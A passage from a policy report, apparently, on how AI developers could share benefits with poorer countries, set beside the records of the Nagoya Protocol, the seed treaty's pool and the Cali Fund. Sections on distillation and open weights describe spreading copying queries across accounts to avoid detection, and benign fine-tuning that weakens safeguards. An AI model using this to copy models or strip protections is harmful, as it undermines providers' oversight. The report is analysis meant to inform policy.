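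Biology matters even more to poorer countries, since research on neglected diseases is one of the benefits they most want. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 one-year subscriptions, free at the standard level and $15 a month at the premium level. Heads of laboratories at academic or nonprofit institutions could register and add their staff. But Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* warned that Fable models would block professional questions on biology and drug development, so biologists and chemists would have to use the company's less capable Opus models. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is similar, but it accepts only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and it weighs their biosafety and security controls. A malaria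 laboratory with good scientists but weak compliance staff could be rejected on those grounds. Anthropic also bars residents of several countries, including Myanmar, Sudan and Syria, from its separate programme of free credits for science.

Anthropic's rules already allow one remedy, in which an approved organisation can apply to run a managed service. Its staff use the model, and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A regional centre in Nairobi or Jakarta could pass verification once and then test hospital systems in a dozen countries. An agreement could fund the centre's security controls and subscription. Each additional government would add little risk because it would never use the model itself.

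### Distillation

Hosted access keeps a model's parameters in the data centre, but a developer can still train a weaker model on its answers to a great many questions. This is called distillation, and it gives the weaker model some of the stronger one's abilities. Providers find it hard to detect because each question may be ordinary. They have to look at the volume and range of questions, which a developer can spread across many accounts.

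Providers can forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a copy of it, limit how many queries each customer makes, and try to detect patterns of use that suggest copying. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports, for instance, that Fable 5's filters cover attempts to extract or replicate the model's capabilities. Safeguards against misuse also help, because a model that refuses to write attack code supplies no examples of it for training the copy.

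On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors.

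The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who said the American government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The evidence for both accounts is thin. American officials also have an interest in the first account, as Chinese developers do in the second. If distillation is the main cause, loosely supervised accounts help competitors catch up, and providers have a reason to be strict with customers they can't easily check, many of whom live in poorer countries. If it is a minor cause, such strictness would deny honest users access and delay competitors only slightly.

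Providers can also use distillation to share benefits deliberately. A provider could use its own large model to train a small one that answers questions about maternal health in Amharic, test the small model for dangerous abilities and give it away. The recipient would own a useful model that runs on cheap equipment. An agreement that banned all distillation would rule this out, so the drafters should ban only unauthorised distillation.

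### The case for and against open weights

Developers who release open weights give up all six controls listed for hosted access. Supporters see that loss of control as much of the benefit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists other benefits besides independence from the supplier and control of one's own data. Users can run a model where the internet is unreliable and adapt it to languages and tasks that its developer would not prioritise. Researchers can examine its parameters directly, which some safety work requires.

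The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models and so has a commercial interest in the argument. It nevertheless states the dangers of open models plainly. Users can pass on copies stripped of their safeguards, and the developer can't see who is misusing the model. When someone discovers a flaw, the developer can't repair the copies already in use. A correction reaches only the users who choose to install it, whereas the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once.

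Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect. A university that adapts an open model to Hausa for use in schools could therefore make it less safe without noticing. This weakens the argument about local languages, because the adaptation that makes the model useful may also damage its safeguards. A release meant to share benefits would need to include tests that local developers can run after adapting the model, and money to run them.

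The size of the largest open models limits both who can misuse them and who can benefit from them. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A district hospital can't run one for the same reason. Poor people benefit from these models chiefly when a nearby organization, such as a university or a local cloud company, has the chips to host them. Small open models are less dangerous and reach more people directly.

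The framework recommends that developers set the warning levels in their safety tests lower for open models than for closed ones, because they can't intervene after an open model is released. It does not call for an end to frontier releases. The recommendation seems right, but it creates a problem for anyone who promises open weights in an international agreement, because the developer can't know whether it may keep the promise until it has tested the model. An agreement could instead promise open weights for the strongest model that passes an agreed test, and hosted access to stronger models.

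### Removing one ability before release

A developer might avoid choosing between releasing a model and restricting access to it by releasing one that never learned the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026 and released as open weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

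The removal doubled the number of the test's tasks that the model failed, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of the skill of breaking into computers consists of reading code, noticing mistakes and planning, which a model learns from ordinary programming. Moonshot could hardly have removed these abilities without spoiling the product. The same difficulty limits the filters on hosted models, because a competitor who distils only permitted programming answers may still acquire part of the hacking ability.

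An 81% score on one test does not establish how much the model would help a criminal against a defended network. Removal may work better for abilities that depend on rare facts, as some weapons work does, than for those that come from general skill. Anyone with the weights can also try to teach the model the missing material, and Moonshot can't prevent this. A developer that relies on removal should therefore have testers try to restore the ability before release, and should judge the model by what it can do afterwards. By that standard, an 81% score is a poor reason for confidence.

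### How long withholding lasts

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 by one broad index of ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months. The lag could lengthen if their developers stopped publishing weights, and it may differ from one skill to another. Even without open releases or distillation, training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of doing so falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years.

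Withholding a model therefore mostly gives people time to prepare, and its value depends on what they do with that time. Anthropic later explained that Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, was meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. A few months can be enough to repair widely used software, but that is far too short to develop and distribute vaccines against a new biological threat, so the case for never releasing a dangerous ability is stronger in biology.

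A short lag between closed and open models also makes it more urgent to share defensive uses widely. If an open model with strong hacking skills appears six months after a closed one, banks in countries with early access can spend those months repairing their systems. Banks elsewhere will still have the same flaws when attackers can download the open model, so withholding the closed one will have done little to protect them. A provider that limits access to give defenders a head start should include defenders in poorer countries, at least through services that deliver repairs without exposing the model.

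A government is unlikely to accept burdensome conditions in return for hosted access if it expects to download a comparable model soon. Access to the model itself will therefore probably lose value quickly as an inducement to cooperate on safety. Providers can still offer what a download lacks, such as computing power to run the model, support in local languages and regular updates.

### Cost, language and connection

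An account may bring little benefit to a clinic that can't afford to use it. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens the model writes, where a token is often a short word or part of one. If a nurse sends 2,000 tokens of notes and treatment guidelines and receives a 500-token answer, the exchange costs 3.6 cents. A clinic that asked a hundred such questions a day would pay about $108 a month, which is trivial for a hospital in Geneva but a serious expense for a rural health post. Cheaper models would often be good enough, and a sponsor could pay the bill, but after a one-year subsidy like the one offered to scientists, the clinic would have to find the money itself.

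The same service can cost more and work less well in languages other than English. Models divide text in many languages into more tokens than the same content in English, so if the nurse's language needs twice as many, the clinic's bill doubles to about $216. She may also have no easy way to tell when an answer is wrong. Safety protections are weaker in some languages too, which gives providers their own reason to pay for local data and testing.

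Hosted access also requires a working internet connection for every query. A clinic whose connection fails every afternoon can't rely on a hosted model. A small open model on the clinic's laptop would keep working through the outage as long as the battery lasted, and releasing it would carry far less risk than releasing a frontier model.

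## Making each user bargain for access: the record of the Nagoya Protocol

An agreement to share benefits needs a trigger, the event that creates the duty to share. The trigger could be receiving a sample, selling a product or earning more than a certain profit. The Nagoya Protocol sets it as early as possible by requiring users to bargain with the supplying country before they start work. In theory, this gives the supplying country a great deal of control. The protocol came into force in 2014, so there are now more than eleven years of results.

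### From permit to checkpoint

Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to test a shrub that grows in Cameroon.

1. The company applies to the Cameroonian authority for prior informed consent, which is permission from a country that knows what the applicant plans to do. In Cameroon this consent lasts for one year.
2. During that year the company negotiates mutually agreed terms, the contract that sets what it owes, with whoever provides the shrub.
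3. The authority issues a permit and posts it on the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, a public website. The posted permit becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. According to Plant Success' *Certificate of Compliance with the Nagoya Protocol* (2022), it identifies the user and the material, confirms that consent and terms exist, and records whether the use is commercial.
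4. In France, the company declares its use of the shrub at a checkpoint, an office that collects information about how people use foreign genetic resources. Governments have given this job to patent offices, customs posts, research funders and medicines regulators, among others. European Union rules require declarations from researchers and again at the final stage of product development.
5. The checkpoint reports to Cameroon through the Clearing-House, and Cameroon can compare the actual use with the contract.

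Cameroon depends heavily on the checkpoint because Cameroonian officials have no power to inspect a laboratory in Lyon. The protocol therefore needs the governments of both supplying and user countries to do their part. It also lets supplying countries waive the consent requirement, and 21 have done so.

### What the protocol has delivered

The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) prepared the fullest official account, *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), for the protocol's second review. It includes figures up to 9 March 2026. Only 96 of the 142 member countries had sent in their national reports, and the secretariat filled some of the gaps from other documents.

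| What the country has done | Countries, out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Adopted at least some rules on access and benefit sharing | 110 |
| Required prior informed consent | 74 |
| Issued permits | 64 |
| Published at least one international certificate | 34 |
| Received money for access to genetic resources | 28 |
| Set up at least one checkpoint | 65 |
| Collected information from users at a checkpoint | 33 |
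| Published a checkpoint report | 15 |

Governments have been better at writing rules than at using them. Even among the 110 countries with rules, only 66 said they had all the rules they needed.

India published the first certificate in October 2015. The Clearing-House held 146 certificates by February 2018 and 6,269 by March 2026. Later that month the total reached 6,311, of which India had issued 3,561, according to figures from its environment ministry in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet. France had issued 964 and Spain 320, so the three countries accounted for about three-quarters of the certificates. A certificate is evidence of consent and a contract, but it does not prove that the user has paid anything.

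Twenty-three countries put a figure on the benefits they had received. The secretariat estimates the total since the protocol came into force at about $53 million, or less than $5 million a year worldwide. India received $34.6 million, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million. The other twenty countries shared about $8.5 million, and ten of them reported less than $100,000 each.

The true total is probably higher. Many countries do not track benefits, South Korea keeps its figures confidential to protect companies' trade secrets, and South Africa left out payments made directly to harvesters. Even if the total were five times as large, it would average only about $23 million a year.

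India's payments also look smaller once divided among their recipients. The government says they have benefited more than 210 individuals and 10,414 local biodiversity committees. If the committees had received the entire $34.6 million, each would have had about $3,300 over the whole period, which could pay for a tree nursery but would not change a district's economy.

### Where benefits arrived and where they did not

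Bhutan can trace its money unusually well. It received $35,539 for access to traditional knowledge about its natural resources, and $29,096 went directly to the community groups that provided the resources and knowledge. The rest went into a national fund. One community makes massage balms from a relative of ginger with technical help from the government's biodiversity centre. A contract between a community, a pharmaceutical company and the government covers a soap and a health supplement. But officials could not identify the community that had provided shilajit, a natural substance sold as a supplement, so the company signed with the government alone.

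Ethiopia reported only $71,022 in monetary benefits, but one of its projects brought benefits that this figure probably doesn't include. A benefit-sharing agreement over East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity infrastructure that gives the village of Lemat pumped water around the clock.

Another Ethiopian contract shows how much can depend on later sales. It provided $50,000 at the start, $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5% of net profits. Over ten years the fixed payments would come to $70,000. The company would have to make $2 million in profit before the royalty matched that sum.

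Many products never make such profits. In the 1990s, before the protocol existed, Costa Rica made agreements with the pharmaceutical sector under the same principle. It now reports that the agreements brought no significant benefits, which it attributes to the nature of the industry. During the past decade it has worked with makers of cosmetics, plant medicines and supplements, whose products reach the market sooner.

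A country can also ask for too much. Peru set the rate for using traditional knowledge at 15% of net sales, and told the secretariat that users considered this too high, which may have made agreements harder to reach. Because the rate applies to sales rather than profits, the charge can exceed a product's entire profit. A company with sales of $1 million and a profit of $100,000 on a product would owe $150,000 at Peru's rate and make a loss. Ethiopia's royalty on the same product would be $3,500.

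Among the protocol's members, twenty-two countries reported access fees or upfront payments for genetic resources, compared with twelve that reported payments tied to later success (milestone payments, royalties or licence fees).

### Delay and legal uncertainty

Some of the clearest examples of delay involve influenza viruses, which researchers need quickly. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* (Katee and Tiambo, 2021) describes a candidate vaccine virus that fell under French access law and took three extra months to reach manufacturers. In Switzerland, manufacturers lost three weeks because it was unclear how the consent process worked and who counted as the virus's "user". Some influenza centres in Southeast Asia and South America sent their viruses too late for the meeting that decides the composition of the seasonal vaccine.

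Katee and Tiambo work at a livestock research institute, so they have a professional interest in easy access to genetic material. They also repeat an argument from the head of the drug industry's international federation, whose members would have to pay under many benefit-sharing contracts. He argued that if China had followed the protocol in 2020, it could have negotiated with each country separately before sharing the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus. His example is weaker evidence than the influenza delays because China published the sequence quickly, governments disagree about whether the protocol covers sequences, and a country can choose not to require consent.

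However, the rules vary widely. *Navigating the policy landscape* (Geng and Yu, 2026) examined the laws of all 193 UN members and found that 93 had binding rules covering pathogens. These rules differ in their contract requirements, penalties and treatment of sequence data. A laboratory collecting samples in ten countries could therefore face ten different procedures during one outbreak.

Spain can reduce the delay in an emergency by granting immediate provisional access, on the condition that the user negotiates terms within six months. A user who fails to do so must hand over the net profits made during the provisional period. The idea is promising, but Spain has used it only once.

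Outside emergencies, users often struggle to find out what the law requires. Only 30 countries have published their access procedures on the Clearing-House, and only 11 have published model contract clauses. Regulators have trouble too. German officials investigating possible violations asked supplying countries whether their rules applied, and some never replied. Germany had to drop those cases even though someone may have broken the law. British officials could not check 62,973 research projects by hand, so they built an automated tool to search them for projects that the protocol might cover.

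Much of this burden falls on people with little money to share. Most of the permits countries reported were for non-commercial research. Malaysia lets non-commercial researchers sign a declaration of their purpose in place of a full benefit-sharing agreement. Costa Rica is considering a bill that would require consent only for commercial use. These exemptions would save time, but they create a loophole if a university project later leads to a product. A country that grants them needs a rule requiring researchers to return and negotiate if their purpose becomes commercial.

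The official totals do not include research that scientists abandoned or moved to a country with simpler rules, so they can't show whether the $53 million was worth more than the work the protocol prevented.

### Whether weak enforcement explains the low payments

Defenders of the protocol can reply that governments have never properly enforced it. The review's draft key findings, reproduced in IIFB's *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026), call the limited progress on checkpoints "concerning". They also link poor enforcement to the burdens that users complain about, because countries that fear losing track of their resources abroad tend to adopt more cautious access rules. Better checks in the user's country might therefore make permits easier to get.

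Enforcement has been limited. By March 2026, fifteen countries had published 371 checkpoint reports, about one for every 17 certificates. Of the 78 countries with measures to make users respect other countries' access rules, only 19 had dealt with a violation. Germany had imposed fines in two cases, and the United Kingdom had sent 12 advisory letters. The CBD Secretariat describes the level of identified violations as very low, but this may be because authorities seldom check for them. The United States, home to many large drug and biotechnology companies, has not joined the protocol.

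Missing checkpoints are only part of the explanation. In the UN's group of Western European and other states, 94% of the protocol's members have a checkpoint, compared with 35% in Africa, so the gap is smallest in a region with many commercial users. Most permits are for non-commercial research, which would bring in little money even with perfect compliance unless it led to a product. Stronger enforcement would probably raise the total, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many products use foreign material without a contract.

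Defenders also ask for patience, since a product can take decades to reach the market. This is a fair point about contracts signed in 2020, but it is less convincing for Costa Rica's drug agreements, which have had about thirty years to pay off.

The best argument for the protocol is that it brings countries benefits other than money. Of the 74 countries that require consent, 59 reported receiving such benefits. In the Comoros, the Spanish company PharmaMar trained divers, provided laboratory equipment and funded doctoral studies as part of its research on marine invertebrates. Malawi's partnerships with British institutions helped it acquire DNA sequencing systems and a mobile laboratory. Its researchers also received genomics training, and partner institutions funded several doctoral students. A country can use these skills and machines long after a project ends, even if the project never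 produces anything to sell.

The count of 59 countries is still a poor measure of how much they gained. The most common benefit was information and research results, which could mean a valuable dataset or a copy of a published article. Some governments counted drafting their access laws as a benefit. The draft findings recommend that countries document the quality, value and delivery of non-monetary benefits, and the draft decision for the October 2026 conference in Yerevan encourages them to report who received the benefits. Until they do, examples like Malawi's are better evidence of what countries gained than the total.

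### If each country bargained with each AI developer

A government could copy this approach by attaching terms to something an AI developer wants. Suppose Malawi's health ministry holds thousands of chest X-rays with doctors' notes, and a developer wants to use them to train a diagnostic model. The ministry could ask for money, hosted access to the model for its hospitals and training for its staff. Because the ministry controls the files, it can withhold them until the developer signs an agreement.

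The same ministry would have much less power over text that Malawians have already posted online. A developer can collect that text without asking, as companies do with published genetic sequences. A country can therefore use data in this kind of bargain only while someone there controls access to it.

Once the developer has the X-rays, Malawi has the same problem as Cameroon with its shrub: it can't tell whether the developer has used them in a second model or passed them to a partner. It would need a checkpoint in the developer's country, perhaps a regulator that asked about restricted datasets before a model went on sale. Auditors would also need access to the training records, because the finished model may not clearly show which X-rays it was trained on.

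A government could instead demand benefits in return for permission to operate in its market. This is easier to check, since officials can see whether a company is selling to hospitals and banks. But the strength of the threat to withhold permission depends on how valuable the market is. India could probably obtain concessions from most developers, while a developer might stay out of a small country, whose people would then lose both the service and the payment. Separate bargaining under the Nagoya Protocol has sent about two-thirds of the reported money to India, and there is no obvious reason to expect a more even result in AI.

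The number of negotiations would also be a burden. If 142 countries each bargained with ten developers, they would need 1,420 contracts, many of them negotiated by officials with little experience of AI. The protocol's members report similar shortages of expertise, including in genetics and contract negotiation. Standard clauses would help, as would a regional team of lawyers and engineers shared by several governments.

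Smaller countries would do well to ask for benefits up front. If the developer mixed Malawi's X-rays with data from fifty other countries, a royalty on the profits from the X-rays would be hard to calculate. Equipment, training and several years of prepaid hosted access would be easier to value and check. The ministry would give up a share of the profits from any great success, but few small suppliers have received such a share under the biological contracts.

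Separate bargains could also spread dangerous capabilities, a risk that most contracts over plants do not carry. A developer competing for a large country's health records might offer the weights of a powerful model to win the deal. Both parties would gain, but any dangerous capability could spread to people in countries that had no part in the negotiation. If the contract were confidential, other governments might not learn of the offer until after the transfer. Governments would need to agree on common limits on what any developer could offer, and leave the parties free to bargain within them. Within those limits, separate contracts have an advantage, because the supplier can adjust access to each recipient's needs and security.

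Countries can also undercut one another when they hold similar resources. If Tanzania demanded a high price for recordings of spoken Swahili, a developer could go to Kenya. Plants that grow on both sides of a border raise the same problem. Since shortly after adopting the protocol in 2010, its members have discussed a common benefit-sharing mechanism for such cases. In October 2024 they had still not decided whether they needed one, and they put the question off until their 2026 meeting.

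## Paying into a common fund: crop seeds and genetic sequence data

Countries that hold similar resources can avoid undercutting one another by offering them on a single set of terms. Users then pay into a common fund, so nobody has to bargain with each country or work out whose material led to which product. Governments have tried this for crop seeds under the plant treaty, which came into force in 2004, and for genetic sequence data under the Cali Fund. Neither fund has collected much from companies.

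### How the seed pool works

A modern wheat variety can have dozens of ancestors from many countries, so a breeder who had to negotiate over each one might never start. The plant treaty, which now has 155 members, avoids these negotiations through a common pool called the Multilateral System. The pool covers 35 groups of food crops and 29 species grown as animal feed. A breeder who wants fifty wheat samples from a public seed bank signs the treaty's Standard Material Transfer Agreement and receives the seeds.

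The treaty's Governing Body, in which all members sit, adopted that contract in Madrid in 2006. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025), from a service that reports on UN environmental talks, sets out the two ways to pay:

- Under the restricted-product rate, a company pays 0.77% of gross sales of a new product that contains material from the pool. It owes this only if it restricts others from using the product for further research and breeding.
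- Under the whole-crop rate, it pays 0.5% of gross sales of all its products of that crop, whether or not they contain pool material and whether or not others may breed from them.

Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million of a new variety bred from the pool. At the restricted-product rate, the company owes $77,000 if it holds a patent that stops others from breeding with the variety, and nothing if they are free to do so. At the whole-crop rate, it would owe $500,000 in either case. The whole-crop rate becomes cheaper only when restricted varieties containing pool material bring in about 65% of the company's sales of that crop, which few companies would expect when they first ask for samples.

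The system has worked as a way to distribute seeds. Seed banks and research institutes have sent out more than six million samples under the contract, many of them from the centres of CGIAR, a network of publicly funded agricultural research institutes. The samples' value to farmers is harder to determine. In November 2025 the Governing Body was still inviting CGIAR's centres to report, where feasible, on the social and economic effects of the seeds they distribute.

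### Why seed companies have paid so little

Nunhems, a vegetable seed company based in the Netherlands, made the first mandatory payment based on sales in 2018, twelve years after the contract was adopted. It paid about $119,000, which at the 0.77% rate corresponds to sales of roughly $15 million.

Governments have provided most of the money in the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which pays for crop projects in developing countries. At the November 2025 meeting in Lima, Spain pointed out on behalf of the European countries that only 2% of contributions were mandatory payments by users. The private sector made no voluntary contributions in 2024–2025, according to a paragraph that delegates deleted from a draft resolution at the request of the United States.

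The fund has still supported projects, approving 28 in its latest round, worth $11 million in total. If the companies that use the seeds had supplied 2% of that sum, their share would have been $220,000. Nearly all of the money is better described as foreign aid than as payment by those companies.

The main reason is the exemption for products that others may breed from. In many countries, companies protect new varieties with plant breeders' rights, which stop competitors from selling the variety but let them breed from it. A company that relies on these rights owes nothing at the restricted-product rate. Patents can restrict breeding, but not every company seeks them and not every country grants them for plants.

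The exemption was sensible because a new variety that anyone can breed from already benefits other breeders, including those in poorer countries. The treaty's negotiators wanted money from companies that took from the pool and then kept others from using the result. But this made the fund's income depend on companies restricting the use of their new varieties, which most of them could avoid doing.

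Slow product development explains some of the early shortfall, as it does under the Nagoya Protocol, but it explains less each year. Breeders can also avoid the contract by using their own collections, varieties already on the market or, increasingly, sequence data.

### The failed reform in Lima

The treaty's members began trying to fix this in 2013. Their working group had met 14 times by the time the members gathered in Lima from 24 to 29 November 2025, but three disputes remained.

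Many developed countries wanted to keep the option of paying for a single use of the pool. Most developing countries wanted a subscription to be the only route, so that a company would pay regularly for access and could not avoid paying through its choice of products. They also wanted payment for sequence data, but many developed countries opposed putting this in the contract because the term had no agreed definition. The remaining dispute was over extending the pool to all crops, which made most developing countries uneasy about losing control of their own plants.

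On the last evening, the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed a compromise. Members would adopt the revised contract at once and settle the payment rates, the thresholds and the longer list of crops at their next session. An advisory group would look at sequence data in the meantime. Switzerland, the United States, Germany, South Korea and several other countries supported the proposal.

India, speaking for the developing countries of Asia and for Latin America and the Near East, objected that the text had arrived late, in English only, after closed negotiations. Uganda, speaking for Africa, would not adopt a contract without a transparent process. The United States said it had no mandate to continue the process after Lima if members did not adopt the contract. The Governing Body decides by consensus, so the reform failed. The meeting's report records the chair's proposal, and the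 2006 rates remain in force.

Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) argue in *Seed Treaty*, an article for the campaign group Third World Network, that the compromise clearly favoured developed countries. *Is Multilateralism Dead?*, in the seed-trade publication Seed World, describes the result as a breakdown that left the world without a deal it urgently needed. The objectors had a strong case on one point. They would have accepted a contract before knowing the price, leaving them less to bargain with when the price came up. But the old contract brings them almost nothing, and the companies that use the pool lose little while it stays in force. Before the meeting, Down To Earth's *At a crossroads of sovereignty and science* (2025) complained that rich countries and seed companies were mostly non-committal about paying.

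### Why sequence data escape the older rules

The seed contract works because somebody has to hand over the seeds, but sequence data can be used without any such handover. A scientist who collects a soil bacterium in Ghana can read its genetic code and post it in a public database, as many scientific journals require. A company in Japan can then download the file, order a synthetic copy of one gene and put it into yeast to make an ingredient for a face cream, without asking Ghana for anything.

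Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) reports that drug, biotechnology and cosmetics firms have used open genetic databases for free, and that many have made large profits from new products.

Extending the Nagoya Protocol's system to every genetic sequence would be difficult even if all governments wanted it. A researcher may compare thousands of sequences to find one useful pattern, and the product may contain none of them. Older database entries don't always record where a sample came from. If a company used sequences from forty countries to reject bad ideas and a sequence from Peru to find a good one, it is not obvious how to divide a royalty among those countries. Governments could close the databases and make each user sign a contract, but that would slow down the many scientists whose work isn't commercial.

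### Charging companies without tracing sequences

At their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity chose instead to charge companies by size. The decision covers sectors that depend heavily on sequence data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and AI services related to sequence data. Companies are to contribute 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue each year if they exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years. The thresholds are $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

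Nobody has to prove which sequence led to which product. An auditor needs only the company's accounts and a judgement about its sector. The two rates give the same payment when profit is 10% of revenue. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would owe $20 million at the profit rate or $10 million at the revenue rate. A young biotechnology company with no profit would owe nothing at the profit rate.

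The fund's designers raised the possibility of collecting $1 billion a year. If companies paid 0.1% of their revenue, those taking part would need combined annual sales of $1 trillion to reach that amount. IDDRI, a French think tank, called the fund "a promising success" and the conference's most significant achievement.

The decision's wording already showed the weakness of voluntary payment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) noted that it gave only an indicative basis for payments, and Net Zero Climate's *What just happened at COP16* highlighted the word "should". The decision leaves it to governments to adopt laws or other measures encouraging companies to pay.

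The high seas treaty covers genetic material and sequence data from waters outside any country's control. Until its members agree how users should pay, it requires developed countries to contribute an extra amount equal to half their share of the treaty's budget.

### Seven thousand dollars

By October 2026 the Cali Fund had received $7,085, compared with a forecast of $1 billion a year. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, lists the three contributors: Prozomix (UK, $5,000), E-BIOM (Belgium, $1,085) and TierraViva AI (UK, $1,000). Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571.

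Judging by the individual payments, the fund's contributors are probably small companies that the decision's request for payment did not cover, and the large companies it did cover have given nothing. If Prozomix used the suggested rates, its $5,000 payment implies revenue of $5 million or a profit of $500,000, in either case a tenth of the relevant threshold. A company exactly at the thresholds for sales and profit would owe $50,000, about seven times everything the fund has received.

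Other money was available for biodiversity. At the convention's next conference, which ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026, governments and other funders announced nearly $2 billion in new funding, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

### What the companies say, and the dispute over who wanted a voluntary fund

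Guilherme Cintra of the drug industry's international federation told AFP that low participation reflected questions about the fund's design, not a lack of commitment to biodiversity. He said the fund overlaps with existing law and relies on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. Several major cosmetics companies did not answer AFP's questions.

Part of the industry's complaint is understandable. The charge covers a company's whole revenue, so a best-selling drug developed without sequence data adds as much to the bill as one with the same sales that depends on such data. This happens because the system does not trace which products use which sequences.

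Companies also worry about paying twice. For example, a cosmetics company might pay the fund and then sell its cream in a country whose own law requires payment for the same sequence data. The fund is supposed to issue certificates of payment, but companies want to know that national authorities will accept them. This worry stems from the negotiations. Ramakrishnan (2024), in *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments*, describes late changes proposed by India that helped developing countries preserve their sovereign rights over genetic resources. A government that keeps those rights can still make its own demands on users.

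Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India described another concern, whether there are safeguards on how recipients will spend the money. Juliette Landry of IDDRI gave the simplest explanation, that incentives are weak and differ between countries, so a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not.

June Rubis, a Bidayuh scholar from Malaysia and a member of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity, gives a harsher account. She said that companies asked for a voluntary fund, got one and then spent two years delaying their contributions, in a statement quoted in Santamaría's *Termina la COP17 de Biodiversidad* (2026), a report for a Mexican news outlet. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) links the nearly empty fund to hesitation within industry, which Carbon Brief had earlier reported on the basis of emails.

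The accounts by Rubis and Cintra do not directly contradict each other, because companies could have lobbied for voluntary payment and also have real objections to the result. Emails showing that a company hesitated fit either account, since it might have had doubts about the certificates or been waiting for others to pay. Evidence that companies opposed compulsory payment in private while promising to contribute would support Rubis more strongly. The federation would strengthen its case by naming a design under which its members would pay.

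### What governments settled in Yerevan

Three days before the conference ended, its president invited ministers to discuss the questions that were still open. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* lists them. Should companies calculate their payments on total revenue, or be allowed to count only revenue from products that use sequence data? Should the fund's steering committee issue certificates immediately, or wait for a review? Should the committee start distributing money under a formula drawn up by experts, or wait until governments have refined it?

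The president's draft decision, Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, proposed answers to all three:

- The rates of 1% of profit and 0.1% of revenue would stay, and would remain indicative. A new working group would consider charging by product or service and report to the next conference, in 2028.
- The steering committee would receive support to issue yearly certificates on a transitional basis. Every payment would earn a receipt, but only users who paid on the terms in the draft would earn a certificate.
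- The committee could distribute money before the 2028 conference adopts a final formula, but only if the fund reached $150 million.

Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis from a German political foundation, reports that no one objected to the presidency's compromise proposals in the final session. Carbon Brief reports that countries signed off on all the major texts. The president's draft is therefore a reasonable guide to what they decided about sequence data. Delegates could have changed details at the end, though, so anyone drafting a similar fund should check the official decision before copying its terms.

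Under the draft, companies would still not have to pay, and national measures on access and benefit sharing would not be affected. A transitional certificate would prove that a company had paid the fund, but because national measures would still apply, it could not by itself stop a country from charging the company again. The draft invites governments to explain what they would need to do to give the certificates legal effect, including any changes to their own laws.

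Charging by product might answer the drug industry's complaint, and a United Nations transcript of preparatory talks records governments discussing the idea in August 2026. A company with $10 billion in revenue might then report that only $1 billion came from products that used sequence data, which would cut its bill from $10 million to $1 million at the 0.1 percent revenue rate. Someone would have to check that claim, so governments would again need to ask how a laboratory had used particular data, which the original design had made unnecessary.

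The floor of $150 million is about 21,000 times what the fund held in October. The draft would give half the money to developing countries and countries moving to a market economy. It would distribute 70% of that half according to an index of their importance for biodiversity, 20% in equal shares and 10% according to national income per person. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, with 90% of it, or $67.5 million at the floor, for those in developing countries and countries in transition. A floor avoids spending more on administration than on grants, but it also means that early contributors can't point to anything their money has achieved.

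### Which causes the evidence can separate

The table compares the terms of the two funds with what companies have paid.

| | Plant treaty's fund | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|
| What a company uses | Seeds from a pool | Sequence data from open databases |
| Must it agree to terms first? | Yes, by signing the contract | No |
| When is payment due? | When it restricts others' use of a product containing pool material, or if it chose the whole-crop rate | Never as a legal duty; large companies in listed sectors "should" pay each year |
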